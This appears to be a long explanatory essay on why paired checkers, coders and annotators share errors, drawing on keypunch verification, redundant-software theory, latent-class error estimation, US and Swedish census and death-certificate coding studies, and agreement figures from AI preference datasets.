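Suppose each keypunch operator errs once in 1,000 characters, and two operators who err on the same character hit the same wrong key one time in ten. Then both make the same error, and verification misses it, once in 1,000 × 1,000 × 10 characters, or once in ten million. At the usual 8,000 keystrokes an hour, a verifier operator would miss one such error in 1,250 hours of keying.

Annotators make more errors than that, and they usually have fewer answers to choose from. With two possible labels, only one is wrong, so any two errors on the same item match and c is 1. If each annotator errs on 10 per cent of items, both err on one item in 100, which is 100,000 times the rate for the keypunch operators.

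Extra categories help only if people's errors are spread among them. If annotators sort items into five categories and their errors fall evenly on the four wrong ones, c is a quarter. If nearly everyone who errs confuses the same two categories, c stays close to 1, as it does for operators who read a clerk's 1 as a 7. An eight-point preference scale also makes exact matches less likely, but a developer loses that advantage by reducing each rating to a choice between two answers.

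### Uneven difficulty

These calculations assume that every item is equally likely to cause an error. Software engineers once made a similar assumption when they tried to protect aircraft and reactors against programming errors by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and comparing the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that such programs do not necessarily fail independently, even if the teams do not communicate. Many had assumed that they would, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001).

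Their argument applies equally to annotators. Let t be the share of a large pool of annotators who would get a particular item wrong. A developer picks two of them at random, and they work without seeing each other's answers. The first errs on this item with probability t. So does the second, whatever the first did, so both err with probability t × t. To get figures for the whole dataset, take averages over all the items:

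chance that one annotator errs = mean of t = m

chance that both err = mean of t² = m² + v

Here v is the variance of t, the average squared distance between t and its mean. It is zero if every item has the same t. Otherwise it is positive, and two annotators working independently will both err on the same item at a rate higher than m².

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin shows tails 40 per cent of the time, and under another 60 per cent. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each shows tails half the time overall. But the chance of two tails is the average of 16 and 36 per cent, which is 26 per cent instead of the 25 per cent expected if the tosses were independent.

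The effect is much larger when a few items are very hard. Suppose two annotators each label 10,000 items with one of two labels, and each gets 10 per cent wrong. In one dataset, every item has a t of 10 per cent. In the other, nine tenths of the items have a t of 2 per cent and the rest have a t of 82 per cent, so the average is also 10 per cent.

| | Equal difficulty | Uneven difficulty |
|---|---|---|
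| Errors by each annotator | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shared errors | 100 | 676 |
| Disagreements | 1,800 | 648 |
| Agreement rate | 82% | 93.5% |
| One annotator's errors exposed by the other | 90% | 32% |

In the uneven dataset, the 9,000 easy items produce about 4 shared errors (9,000 × 0.02²) and the 1,000 hard ones about 672 (1,000 × 0.82²). Two annotators disagree when exactly one errs, which has probability 2t(1 − t). That gives 353 disagreements on the easy items and 295 on the hard ones.

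Uneven difficulty therefore raises the agreement rate even though the check misses more errors. When there are only two possible labels, the overall chance of disagreement is 2m(1 − m) − 2v, so uneven difficulty removes two disagreements for every shared error it adds. Here it adds 576 shared errors and removes 1,152 disagreements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, from 0.64 to 0.87 if the two labels are equally common. A developer who compared the two datasets by agreement rate or kappa would choose the one with nearly seven times as many shared errors.

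Littlewood and colleagues explain that if one annotator gets an item wrong, the item is probably hard, so the next annotator is more likely to get it wrong too. The chance that the second errs, given that the first did, is m + v/m. In the uneven dataset this is 67.6 per cent, compared with the second annotator's overall error rate of 10 per cent.

Errors can be correlated even when they are rare. In the Japanese transplant register, a different operator missed 12 per cent of the errors. About 42 fields that everyone misread the same way, out of more than 100,000, would be enough to explain this.

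Because t is a share of the pool, it also depends on how many annotators share a habit. If one annotator in 50 judges reviews by keywords, that habit adds at most 2 percentage points to t on the reviews it affects. If four in five do, t is about 80 per cent on those reviews.

The formula gives an average over all the pairs a developer might pick. A particular pair of annotators may have weaknesses that overlap completely or not at all. In the best-known test of the software version, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found that programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced failures about tenfold on average. But the groups varied, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

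### A second annotator who finds different items hard

What if the second annotator comes from another pool? Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Let t₁ be the chance that someone from the first pool gets an item wrong, and t₂ the chance for the second pool, with means m₁ and m₂. Then

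chance that both err = m₁ × m₂ + covariance of t₁ and t₂

The covariance is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both pools. It is negative if items that are hard for one pool tend to be easy for the other, and two annotators then share fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent.

In the uneven dataset, suppose the second annotator comes from a pool whose members have a 10 per cent chance of error on every item, including those that are hard for the first pool. This annotator makes as many errors as a colleague from the first pool, but shared errors fall from 676 to 100, and the second labelling exposes 900 of the first annotator's 1,000 errors instead of 324. The agreement rate drops from 93.5 to 82 per cent, so anyone judging the change by agreement would think it had made the labels worse.

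### What an agreement rate rules out

The rate at which two annotators agree limits how accurate they can be. At best, both are right whenever they agree and one is right whenever they disagree, so if their agreement rate is a, their average accuracy is at most a + (1 − a)/2, or (1 + a)/2. Annotators who agree on 82 per cent of items can't average more than 91 per cent accuracy, and those who agree on 93.5 per cent can't average more than about 96.8 per cent.

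Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, prove this ceiling and show that there is no matching floor. With more than two labels, annotators could be wrong on every item, whatever their agreement rate. With two labels, one of two annotators who disagree must be right, so their average accuracy can't fall below (1 − a)/2, or about 3 per cent at 93.5 per cent agreement.

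Grimmer and colleagues were criticizing a common practice in the social sciences. Two assistants code a sample of documents, and the researchers rewrite the categories and retrain the assistants until agreement reaches a threshold, typically 70 to 80 per cent. The researchers then ignore the remaining disagreements. In one example, two students coded 121 news stories and agreed on 88 per cent. One put 12 per cent of the stories in a category for inequality and the other put 11 per cent there. Although the two shares were close, Grimmer and colleagues could say only that the true share lay between 0 and 19 per cent after allowing for coding errors and the small sample.

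Even this range rests on a favourable assumption, which they call "wisdom of the coders", that the answers coders agree on are right. They also describe how to relax this assumption, but then somebody has to decide how pessimistic to be.

Retraining until people agree can also turn disagreements into shared errors. Suppose half the pool misunderstands a rule that affects 1,000 items. Two annotators will disagree on about 500 of them and both be wrong on about 250. If retraining then teaches everyone the wrong reading, the disagreements disappear and both annotators are wrong on all 1,000. Teaching everyone the right reading also removes every disagreement, so the agreement rate rises by the same amount in both cases.

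### Adding more annotators

A developer might respond by paying for three or five labels per item and keeping the majority answer. With three annotators, the majority is wrong if all three err or exactly two do:

t³ + 3t²(1 − t)

For an easy item with a t of 2 per cent, this comes to about 0.1 per cent. For a hard item with a t of 82 per cent it comes to 91 per cent, so the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single annotator. Eckhardt and Lee prove the general rule for odd numbers of voters. More of them make the majority more reliable where t is below one half, and less reliable where t is above it. The two datasets of 10,000 items would end up with these numbers of wrong labels:

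| Annotators per item | Equal difficulty | Uneven: easy items | Uneven: hard items | Uneven: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 280 | 11 | 914 | 925 |
| 5 | 86 | 1 | 956 | 957 |
| Very many | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the items are equally difficult, five annotators remove more than 90 per cent of the errors. In the dataset with uneven difficulty, three annotators remove only 7.5 per cent, and five do worse than three. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in a hypothetical case where the system's reliability peaked at seven programs.

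If no item misleads more than half of the pool, a majority vote does better on average than a single annotator. But it may take many more voters to reach a given error rate than the independence calculation suggests. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. By the independence calculation, five programs would have brought the chance of a system failure below one in a billion, but 17 were needed.

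Adjudication has the same weakness if the adjudicator comes from the same pool. In the uneven dataset, two annotators disagree on 353 easy items and 295 hard ones. A third annotator from the pool would wrongly settle about 7 of the easy items and 242 of the hard ones. Together with the 676 shared errors, which the adjudicator never sees, that leaves 925 wrong labels. A majority vote of three annotators gives the same total, because two annotators who agree are already a majority. An adjudicator who was always right would still leave the 676 shared errors.

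Extra annotators are more useful if the developer sends every item they disagree on to an expert instead of counting votes. The expert still never sees an item that all the annotators get wrong, however many there are. The chance that five annotators all get a hard item wrong is 0.82⁵, or 37 per cent. If the expert correctly settles every item without a unanimous answer, about 371 errors remain, compared with 676 when there are two annotators. This requires five labels per item and sends about 1,500 items to the expert instead of 648.

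### Estimating error rates without reference answers

Statisticians have tried to learn more from repeated labels than a majority vote can show. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In their example, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

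The method starts with a guess at each patient's true category, such as the most common rating. From these guesses it calculates how often each anaesthetist mistakes one category for another. It then uses these error rates to weight the ratings, which gives better guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Ratings from an anaesthetist who often disagrees with the current guesses get less weight.

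This can work only if the data contain enough information to determine all the unknowns. Suppose two annotators label each answer as acceptable or harmful. There are four possible combinations of labels, and their proportions must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely. But there are five unknowns: the true share of harmful answers and, for each annotator, the chance of missing a harmful answer and the chance of flagging an acceptable one.

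The earlier example of 100 chatbot answers shows the problem. Annotators A and B both called 85 answers acceptable and 5 harmful, and they disagreed about the other 10. Here are two explanations that fit this table exactly:

- Twenty of the answers are harmful. Each annotator misses half of the harmful answers and never raises a false alarm. Both miss the same five by coincidence.
- Slightly fewer than five of the answers are harmful. Each annotator finds all of them, but also mislabels one acceptable answer in 18.

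In both cases, the annotators' errors are independent given the true label. The number of harmful answers that both annotators missed is five in one case and zero in the other, and the table cannot show which is right.

A third annotator supplies the missing information, if certain assumptions hold. Three annotators produce eight combinations of labels, so seven proportions are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns: the share of harmful answers and two error rates for each of the three people. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give this count and show that three is also the minimum for labels with more than two categories.

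To see why a third person helps, let h be the true share of harmful answers. Let j₁ be the chance that annotator 1 calls a harmful answer harmful, minus the chance that they call an acceptable one harmful. Define j₂ in the same way for annotator 2. The share of answers that both call harmful exceeds the share expected by chance by

h(1 − h) × j₁ × j₂

For A and B, the excess is 0.05 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.04. Either a large h with poor annotators or a small h with good ones can produce this figure. Three annotators form three pairs, and the excesses for those pairs show how good the annotators are relative to one another. The pattern among all three labels then determines h.

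The calculation has a second solution, the mirror image of the first explanation. In it, 80 of the 100 answers are harmful, and the annotators call all 80 acceptable and call half of the 20 acceptable answers harmful. This is absurd, but it fits the table equally well. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) rules out such solutions by assuming that a test of any practical value does better than chance. This assumption is usually safe for a dataset as a whole, but it is false for the hard items in the uneven dataset, where 82 per cent of annotators are wrong.

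Hui and Walter also showed that two tests are enough if they are given to two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six free proportions for six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. These estimates are close to results from the study that supplied the sanatorium data, in which the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by laboratory culture. That comparison could not check the false alarm rates, since all 362 patients had the disease.

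A developer could copy this design by giving two annotators the same two batches, with different shares of harmful answers in each. But Hui and Walter's method, like the calculation for three annotators, requires errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. They thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is harder to justify for two annotators who follow the same instructions.

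Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients. These shared errors raise agreement and make the estimated error rates too low. Suppose that, in the uneven dataset, each of the two labels is the right one for half of the easy items and half of the hard ones. If three annotators label every item, a model that assumes independent errors will fit the data perfectly but put each annotator's error rate at 3.4 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

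With four annotators there are 15 free proportions for nine unknowns, so the statistician can use the spare ones to test the model. The model predicts that the four will split two against two on about 63 of the 10,000 items, but they will do so on about 151, which shows that something is wrong with the independence assumption. Walter and Irwig caution that such a test may have little power to detect a problem, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

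*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model to include difficulty, and calls the categories it infers "consensus categories". The term is accurate, because labels alone can establish no more than a consensus. In the uneven dataset, 82 per cent of the votes go to one label on half of the hard items and to the other label on the rest. The votes would be exactly the same if the majority were right on all of these items and 18 per cent of annotators were wrong.

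In that case each annotator's error rate would be 3.6 per cent instead of 10, and two annotators would share 36 errors instead of 676. They would still disagree on 648 items. A model could support the more favourable explanation only if it included the assumption that the majority is usually right on hard items too. Hiring a thousand annotators for each item would measure the 82 per cent very precisely but would not show whether those people were right.

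### Preferences and shared tastes

The same problem affects the scores that a reward model learns from preference pairs. Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If d is the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, then

chance that an annotator prefers the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

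where exp is the exponential function. A d of 0 gives 50 per cent, a d of 2 gives 88 per cent and a d of −0.5 gives 38 per cent. Annotators can therefore disagree without anyone having made a slip, especially when two answers are close in quality.

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers is more useful, and the first answer is longer. In one case, it really is better, with a true difference of plus 2, and the annotators have no bias. In another case, it is slightly worse, with a true difference of minus 0.5, but every annotator has a taste for long answers that adds 2.5 to its score. The annotators then choose as if the difference were

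−0.5 + 2.5 = 2

In both cases, 88 per cent of annotators prefer the longer answer. Two annotators agree if both choose it or both reject it, which happens with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 per cent. Nearly all of these agreements are correct in the case without bias, and nearly all are wrong in the other. The shared taste also makes the annotators look more reliable, because without it they would agree only 53 per cent of the time.

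More labels do not help, because they make the estimate of the 88 per cent more precise without changing the figure itself. The estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points with a thousand labels, and to within about a fifth of a point with 100,000. Having the same annotators compare more answers does not help either. If a taste adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, the labels depend only on the sum of quality and taste, so a reward model that fits them perfectly will learn that sum.

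The developer may still discover, by comparing many pairs of answers of different lengths, that annotators prefer long ones. The labels show how strong this preference is, but they don't show how much of it is justified, because a long answer may be more thorough or merely padded.

Even a small bias in only some of the labels can survive averaging. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions make annotators favour answers that offer immediate emotional support, and they illustrate the effect with invented figures. If 20 per cent of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer such an answer, overall support for it rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. This moves an evenly matched pair from 50 to 53 per cent, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in scores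 that the reward model learns.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this shift from the effect of correlation between annotators. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. By a standard formula for clustered samples, the number of independent annotators who would give an equally precise average is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

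Hiring more groups would make the average more precise, but the 3-point shift would remain.

Training the chatbot can then enlarge the effect. The training algorithm usually includes a penalty, of strength λ, for moving too far from the chatbot's original behaviour. In the ideal case that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, a shift of 0.12 in the difference between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of the chatbot giving the favoured answer over the other by exp(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

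## Double coding in official statistics, checked against experts

Some statistical offices have had experts go over the answers on which ordinary coders agreed, which makes it possible to count shared errors.

Coding is much closer to annotation than keying is. A coder who reads "brain surgeon" on a census form finds the matching entry in a list of occupations and writes down its number. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, counts this as correct even if the person who filled in the form was really a dentist, because the coder's task is only to classify the words. Even so, error rates of 10 to 20 per cent are not uncommon for occupation and industry. These errors are especially damaging in studies of change over time, because someone whose job is coded differently in two successive surveys seems to have changed occupation. In one early Swedish study,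 only 40 per cent of the apparent moves between major occupational groups were real.

### Six coders for every death certificate

The US National Center for Health Statistics coded the medical conditions on almost two million death certificates a year. On each certificate, a doctor had listed the conditions that led to the death, and a coder gave each one a number from the International Classification of Diseases. A computer program then used these codes to determine a single underlying cause of death.

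About 26 coders did this work, in lots of 2,000 to 4,000 certificates. Two more coders independently coded one certificate in ten from each lot, and a computer compared the three sets of codes. If two of the three coders agreed, the office took their code as correct and recorded an error for the third. If the original coder's error rate was above 5 per cent, a fourth coder recoded the whole lot.

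Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, set out to discover how accurate these error rates were. They took 30 of the 472 lots that the office had processed between July 1974 and March 1975, and used the certificates that three people had already coded. This gave them 8,973 records with about 27,700 codes. They then had three more people code every record:

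- A dependent verifier saw the codes of the original coder, known as the production coder, and could change them.
- An adjudicating expert saw the codes of the production coder and one of the two sample coders.
- An independent expert saw nobody else's codes.

Six experts took turns in the two expert roles, but no one filled both roles for the same lot. Unlike the other coders, the experts could enter more than one set of codes for a record if they thought more than one was acceptable.

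Harris and French treated the independent expert's codes as the closest thing to the truth. She rejected 5.37 per cent of the production coder's codes, but some of these rejections were her own mistakes. To find them, the researchers looked at codes on which the two experts differed. If at least three of the other four coders had sided with the adjudicating expert, they decided that the independent expert was wrong. After they had removed 303 charges in this way, 1,180 production errors remained, a rate of 4.27 per cent. They could then compare this with the rates that the ordinary checks would have reported:

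| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| Independent expert, corrected for her own errors | 4.27% |
| Three coders, majority code taken as correct | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier | 3.67% |
| Two coders, with an expert settling disagreements | 3.05% |

All three checks gave too low a figure. Two coders with adjudication gave the lowest, because shared errors normally never reach the adjudicator.

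Many of the errors had little effect on the published statistics, because a wrong code for a minor condition often left the underlying cause unchanged. The production coder's error rate was lower for the underlying cause, at 2.21 per cent, and lower still, at 0.94 per cent, when the researchers grouped causes into 17 broad categories.

### Counting the errors behind matching codes

In this study the adjudicating expert coded every record, including those on which the two coders agreed. Harris and French did not publish the number of errors the two coders shared, but their figures allow an estimate.

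The production coder and the sample coder agreed on 25,897 of 27,952 codes, or 93 per cent. Among the 2,055 disagreements, the adjudicating expert found 852 production errors. Over the whole sample she charged the production coder with errors on 4.11 per cent of 27,622 codes, which is about 1,135. So the number of errors she found where the two coders agreed was about

1,135 − 852 = 283

The researchers judged that 140 of the errors she reported were not errors. Even if the two coders had agreed on all 140 of those codes, about 143 shared errors would remain.

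If the two coders had erred independently, each at a rate of 4.27 per cent, they would both have been wrong on about

27,952 × 0.0427² ≈ 51

codes, and would have chosen the same wrong code on fewer still. The estimates of 143 and 283 are about three and five and a half times as high, as one would expect if some certificates were much harder to code than others. Put another way, comparing the two coders' work would have missed between 14 and 25 per cent of the production errors the expert found. In the Japanese transplant register, where the second person only had to copy a form, the figure was about 12 per cent.

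The lower estimate is probably too low, because the researchers found the experts' mistakes by a kind of majority vote. If a badly written diagnosis misled the production coder, both sample coders and the independent expert, and only the adjudicating expert read it correctly, the study would have recorded the mistake as hers.

### What a third coder adds

The three ordinary coders produced the following pattern, with the independent expert's verdict on the code that most of them chose:

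| | Codes | Expert accepted the majority code |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 25,521 | 98.5% |
| Two agreed | 2,556 | 79.8% |
| All three differed | 194 | – |

A split vote was therefore a useful sign that the majority code might be wrong. The expert rejected the majority code about 13 times as often when one coder dissented as when all three agreed. She found the dissenter's code acceptable in 23 per cent of the splits, including some where she found both codes acceptable. When all three coders differed, at least one of their codes was usually acceptable.

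But there were ten times as many unanimous codes as split ones, so even a small error rate among them meant many errors. The expert rejected about 388 unanimous codes, compared with 516 majority codes in the splits. Some of the 388 rejections were her own mistakes. Even if all 303 of the charges that Harris and French removed were against unanimous codes, at least 85 of those codes were wrong. If the three coders had erred independently at a rate of 4.27 per cent, all three would have been wrong on only about two codes.

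These figures also suggest that two coders shared more than 143 errors. In each of the 516 splits where the expert rejected the majority code, two of the three coders had made the same mistake, an average of 172 per pair of coders. Every pair also shared the 85 unanimous errors, so a typical pair shared about 250.

A test of occupation coding at the British census office gave a similar result. Lyberg reports that one expert reviewed codes that a majority had agreed on and found 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of them wrong. Lyberg still considers this better than the usual results of dependent verification, but adds that the test relied on a single expert's judgement.

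The US Census Bureau used three-way coding in its 1960 censuses. For 1970, the US and Swedish census offices saved money by bringing in the third coder only when the first two disagreed. This did not change the final codes, but it removed some warnings of errors, because a third coder could no longer disagree when the first two made the same mistake.

The National Center for Health Statistics made the same change in 1982. Harris, in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program for the National Center*, justified it by the results of the death certificate study. Two coders would agree on more than 93 per cent of codes, and an adjudicator could settle the rest. The change, together with smaller samples, cut the staff time spent measuring the quality of medical coding by 75 per cent.

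Harris concluded that the office could still produce unbiased estimates of its error rate. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which two coders and an adjudicator put the error rate at 3.05 per cent when the best estimate was 4.27. The office's measured error rate was between 2.8 and 3.0 per cent from 1980 to 1982, and was lowest in 1982. The coders may have improved that year, but the new check may also have found fewer of their errors.

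The Census Bureau was still using three-way coding to monitor quality in 1990. It made three copies of a sample of answers about people's jobs, mixed them into different coders' work, and counted an error whenever one coder differed from the other two. The bureau's *Effectiveness of Quality Assurance* (1993) acknowledges that the coder in the minority was not always wrong, and that supervisors sometimes preferred the minority code. It also points out that the overall error rate could never exceed one third, because at most one of the three coders could be in the minority.

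### When careless coders outvote a careful one

Some coders at the death certificate office complained that colleagues who had not read the instructions properly were outvoting them. Lyberg gives an example of how this could happen. One instruction assigns code 111 to a certain diagnosis, but a later one changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis also appears on the certificate. Two careless coders stop at the first instruction and enter 111, so a careful coder who reads on and enters 123 is charged with an error.

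According to Lyberg, staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders generally raised the error rates of good ones, and rejected the idea. Harris and French looked at individual votes. They classed five coders as poor, because almost 30 per cent of their assignments had failed the quality check, and about 21 as good. They then counted how often the independent expert agreed only with the coder who had been outvoted:

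| Outvoted coder | Majority | Expert agreed only with the outvoted coder |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Two good coders | 15.7% |
| Good | One good, one poor | 22.1% |
| Good | Two poor coders | 27.4% |
| Poor | Two good coders | 9.3% |
| Poor | One good, one poor | 18.4% |

The complaint had some basis, since a good coder was more likely to be right when the majority included poor coders. But even against two poor coders, the good coder alone had an acceptable code in little more than a quarter of the splits.

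The voting system made both groups look better than they were. Whenever two coders outvoted a colleague who was right, the office recorded one error against that colleague instead of one against each of the two. Harris and French calculated that this lowered the average good coder's recorded error rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the average poor coder's by about 0.8. The office also recorded an error against all three coders when none of them agreed, which offset part of this effect, but such cases were rare.

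An annotation company that pays or dismisses people based on how often they match the majority has the same problem. It will penalize some annotators for being right and underestimate the errors of those who make the same mistakes as most others.

### When the verifier sees the first code

The dependent verifier in the death certificate study found only 811 of the 1,180 production errors and marked 357 correct codes as wrong. Because the 369 errors she missed were nearly offset by the 357 she wrongly added, she put the production error rate at 4.24 per cent, almost exactly the best estimate of 4.27.

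The 3.67 per cent figure in the earlier table accounts for a difference in procedure. In normal work, a verifier could change a doubtful code without charging anyone with an error, so Harris and French estimated how many of the errors she charged came from such cases and subtracted them.

They also thought that verifiers were more diligent in the study than usual. The verifiers knew that researchers would analyse their work, and they were under no time pressure. In 1973, when the office relied on dependent verification, it paid cash awards for high output and rarely reviewed verifiers' work. Verifiers could accept a code with no effort but had to retype the record to change one. When the office returned to three-way independent coding in 1974, the measured error rate rose from 2.5 to 3.2 per cent, although the coders and their instructions were virtually the same. In another study, verifiers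 missed fewer than half as many errors once they knew that researchers had planted some.

Harris and French reproduce figures that George Minton, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, compiled for different kinds of clerical work. In 1950, verifiers who checked every punched card found 97 per cent of the faulty ones. In 1960, verifiers who checked samples of coding found 50 per cent of the errors in general census items and 30 per cent of those in industry and occupation. Keypunch verifiers had to key each document again, whereas a verifier of codes could read the first coder's answer and accept it. The codes also required more judgement, so a wrong code was easier to believe.

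In the Swedish census of 1965, dependent verification removed a larger share of errors from an easy item than from a harder one. Three especially skilled coders tested the verification by independently recoding a sample of forms, and Lyberg took the code that most of them chose as the reference answer. For the easy item, each person's relationship to the head of the household, production coders had made 19 errors in 1,147 codes, and verifiers had reduced these to 9, removing 53 per cent. For industry, which had a three-digit code, production coders had made 80 errors in 548 codes, and verifiers had reduced these to 53, removing 34 per cent.

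| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before verification | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| Errors removed | 53% | 34% |
| Error rate after verification | 0.8% | 9.7% |

Verification therefore removed a smaller share of the errors where there were the most errors. It added more than 20 per cent to the cost of coding. Lyberg cautions that the error figures may make verification look less effective than it was, because the three skilled coders disagreed on how to code some answers, and a production coder who agreed with the minority was not necessarily wrong. For industry, all three agreed on only 86 per cent of the codes.

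Offices usually gave verification to their best coders, but Lyberg argues that the best coders should have coded first and the weaker ones verified. Suppose good coders make errors on 10 per cent of items and weaker ones on 20 per cent, and that any verifier finds half of the errors. After verification, errors remain on 10 per cent of items if the weaker coders go first, but on only 5 per cent if the good coders do. Planners suggested putting the good coders first for the Swedish censuses of 1965 and 1970, but managers were reluctant to do so. The argument depends on weaker coders being as good as the best at finding errors. Lyberg considered the share of errors found to be fairly stable, but a weak coder who does not know a rule will also fail to notice when somebody else breaks it.

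### Why coders made the same mistakes

The experts in the death certificate study recorded why they considered some certificates ambiguous. The researchers estimated that bad handwriting contributed to just over half of these cases and vague instructions to about as many. "Anaemia" and "uraemia" can look almost identical in a doctor's handwriting. The experts listed them as alternatives nine times and blamed the handwriting in eight of those cases.

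Ambiguity made agreement rarer and less informative. The three ordinary coders agreed on 92 per cent of codes where neither expert saw an ambiguity, but on only 75 per cent where at least one did. When the coders split, the independent expert accepted the minority code in 16 per cent of cases where neither expert saw an ambiguity and 41 per cent where at least one did. In about half of the cases making up that 41 per cent, she accepted the majority code too.

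The codes that caused the most confusion were mostly for rare conditions, which coders seldom encountered. A single mistake in coding a rare condition can matter a great deal. Preliminary figures for 1968 listed a smallpox death in the United States, where the disease had last been recorded in 1953. An investigation found that the patient had had cowpox. People noticed the error because other evidence made a smallpox death very unlikely. An error that moved a death from one common heart condition to another would have attracted no attention.

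Swedish researchers looked for the cause of each error they found in the industry codes of the Labour Force Survey. They could attribute only about 24 per cent of these errors wholly to the coder. Most of the others came from the list of categories or from the reference materials for applying it, which all the coders shared.

Statistics Sweden reduced coding errors by changing its list of occupational categories. In the 1970 census, some categories were finer than the answers people gave. A person's job description might not show whether they belonged under chemists or physicists, but the coder still had to choose one. For 1975, the office merged chemists with physicists and tailors with dressmakers, and told coders to make more use of categories for vague answers. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5 per cent to almost 8. Coders also had fewer questions to deal with, which probably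 helped. The merged categories gave users less detail.

A developer who asked an expert to review the labels both annotators agreed on could likewise have the expert note the reason for each error. If most of the errors came from one unclear instruction, rewriting that instruction would help more than hiring a third annotator.

### How far to trust the experts

All these counts depend on experts, who also made mistakes. When the two experts in the death certificate study coded the same records, they disagreed on 2.2 per cent of the codes, which is more than half the production error rate they were supposed to measure. For 684 records, at least one expert thought more than one coding was acceptable, but both thought so for only 114.

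Seeing other coders' answers also seems to have influenced the experts. The same six people had a measured error rate of 1.26 per cent when they coded alone and 0.56 per cent when they could see two others' answers. They may have coded more accurately, but Harris and French counted an expert as wrong when most of the other coders disagreed with her, so an expert who went along with her colleagues would have looked more accurate whether or not she was. This was one reason Harris and French preferred the independent expert's codes.

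Lyberg reports that five expert coders in Sweden who had helped evaluate the 1970 census coded the same material twice. Each coder's second codes often differed from the first, and for some items the disagreement was considerable. Lyberg concludes that "there are no experts in complex coding", at least in the sense of people who are always right.

Random mistakes by an expert make shared errors look more common than they are, because some of the agreed codes that the expert rejects are correct. Shared training makes shared errors look rarer than they are. Four of the six American experts were supervisors in the coding unit, and the other two were its best coders. If a supervisor had misunderstood a rule and taught the staff that misunderstanding, the ordinary coders and the expert would all have entered the same wrong code, and the study would have counted it as correct. To find such an error,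 the office would have had to consult someone outside the unit, such as the people who wrote the classification.

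## What agreement figures from AI datasets show

Developers of AI datasets often publish an agreement rate without the expert review of every item that the death certificate study had. But some researchers have studied why annotators disagree, and in one case engineers rechecked items that three annotators had already passed.

### Agreement on which answer is better

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize Reddit posts using people's choices between pairs of summaries. Two annotators chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. On a subset that the researchers had also labelled, they agreed with annotators 77 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest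 comparisons to 80 per cent on the easiest. It reached 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparison first, though one of them might have persuaded the other.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported a lower early figure from Anthropic, whose researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Anthropic had judged these workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were, and had not filtered them by agreement.

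*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports agreement rates for two groups of annotators at OpenAI. Those who produced the training data had passed a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but not screened, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The unscreened group was not necessarily better, since its members may have shared more habits, or the screened group may have noticed more to disagree about.

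Later projects report similar figures. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four annotators labelled each pair of answers. To qualify, they had to choose correctly in at least nine of ten pairs where one answer was plainly better. On average, each annotator's choices still matched those of the others 67 per cent of the time, with rates from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent across 11 kinds of task. Since the annotators could judge easy pairs, many of their disagreements probably arose because the answers were close in quality.

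The annotators for *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, agreed on 70 per cent of judgements about helpfulness and 86 per cent of those about harmlessness. They were all students, and for each prompt they received a list of features to consider, some of them written by an AI model. A shared checklist helps people agree, but if it leaves out something important, they may all overlook it.

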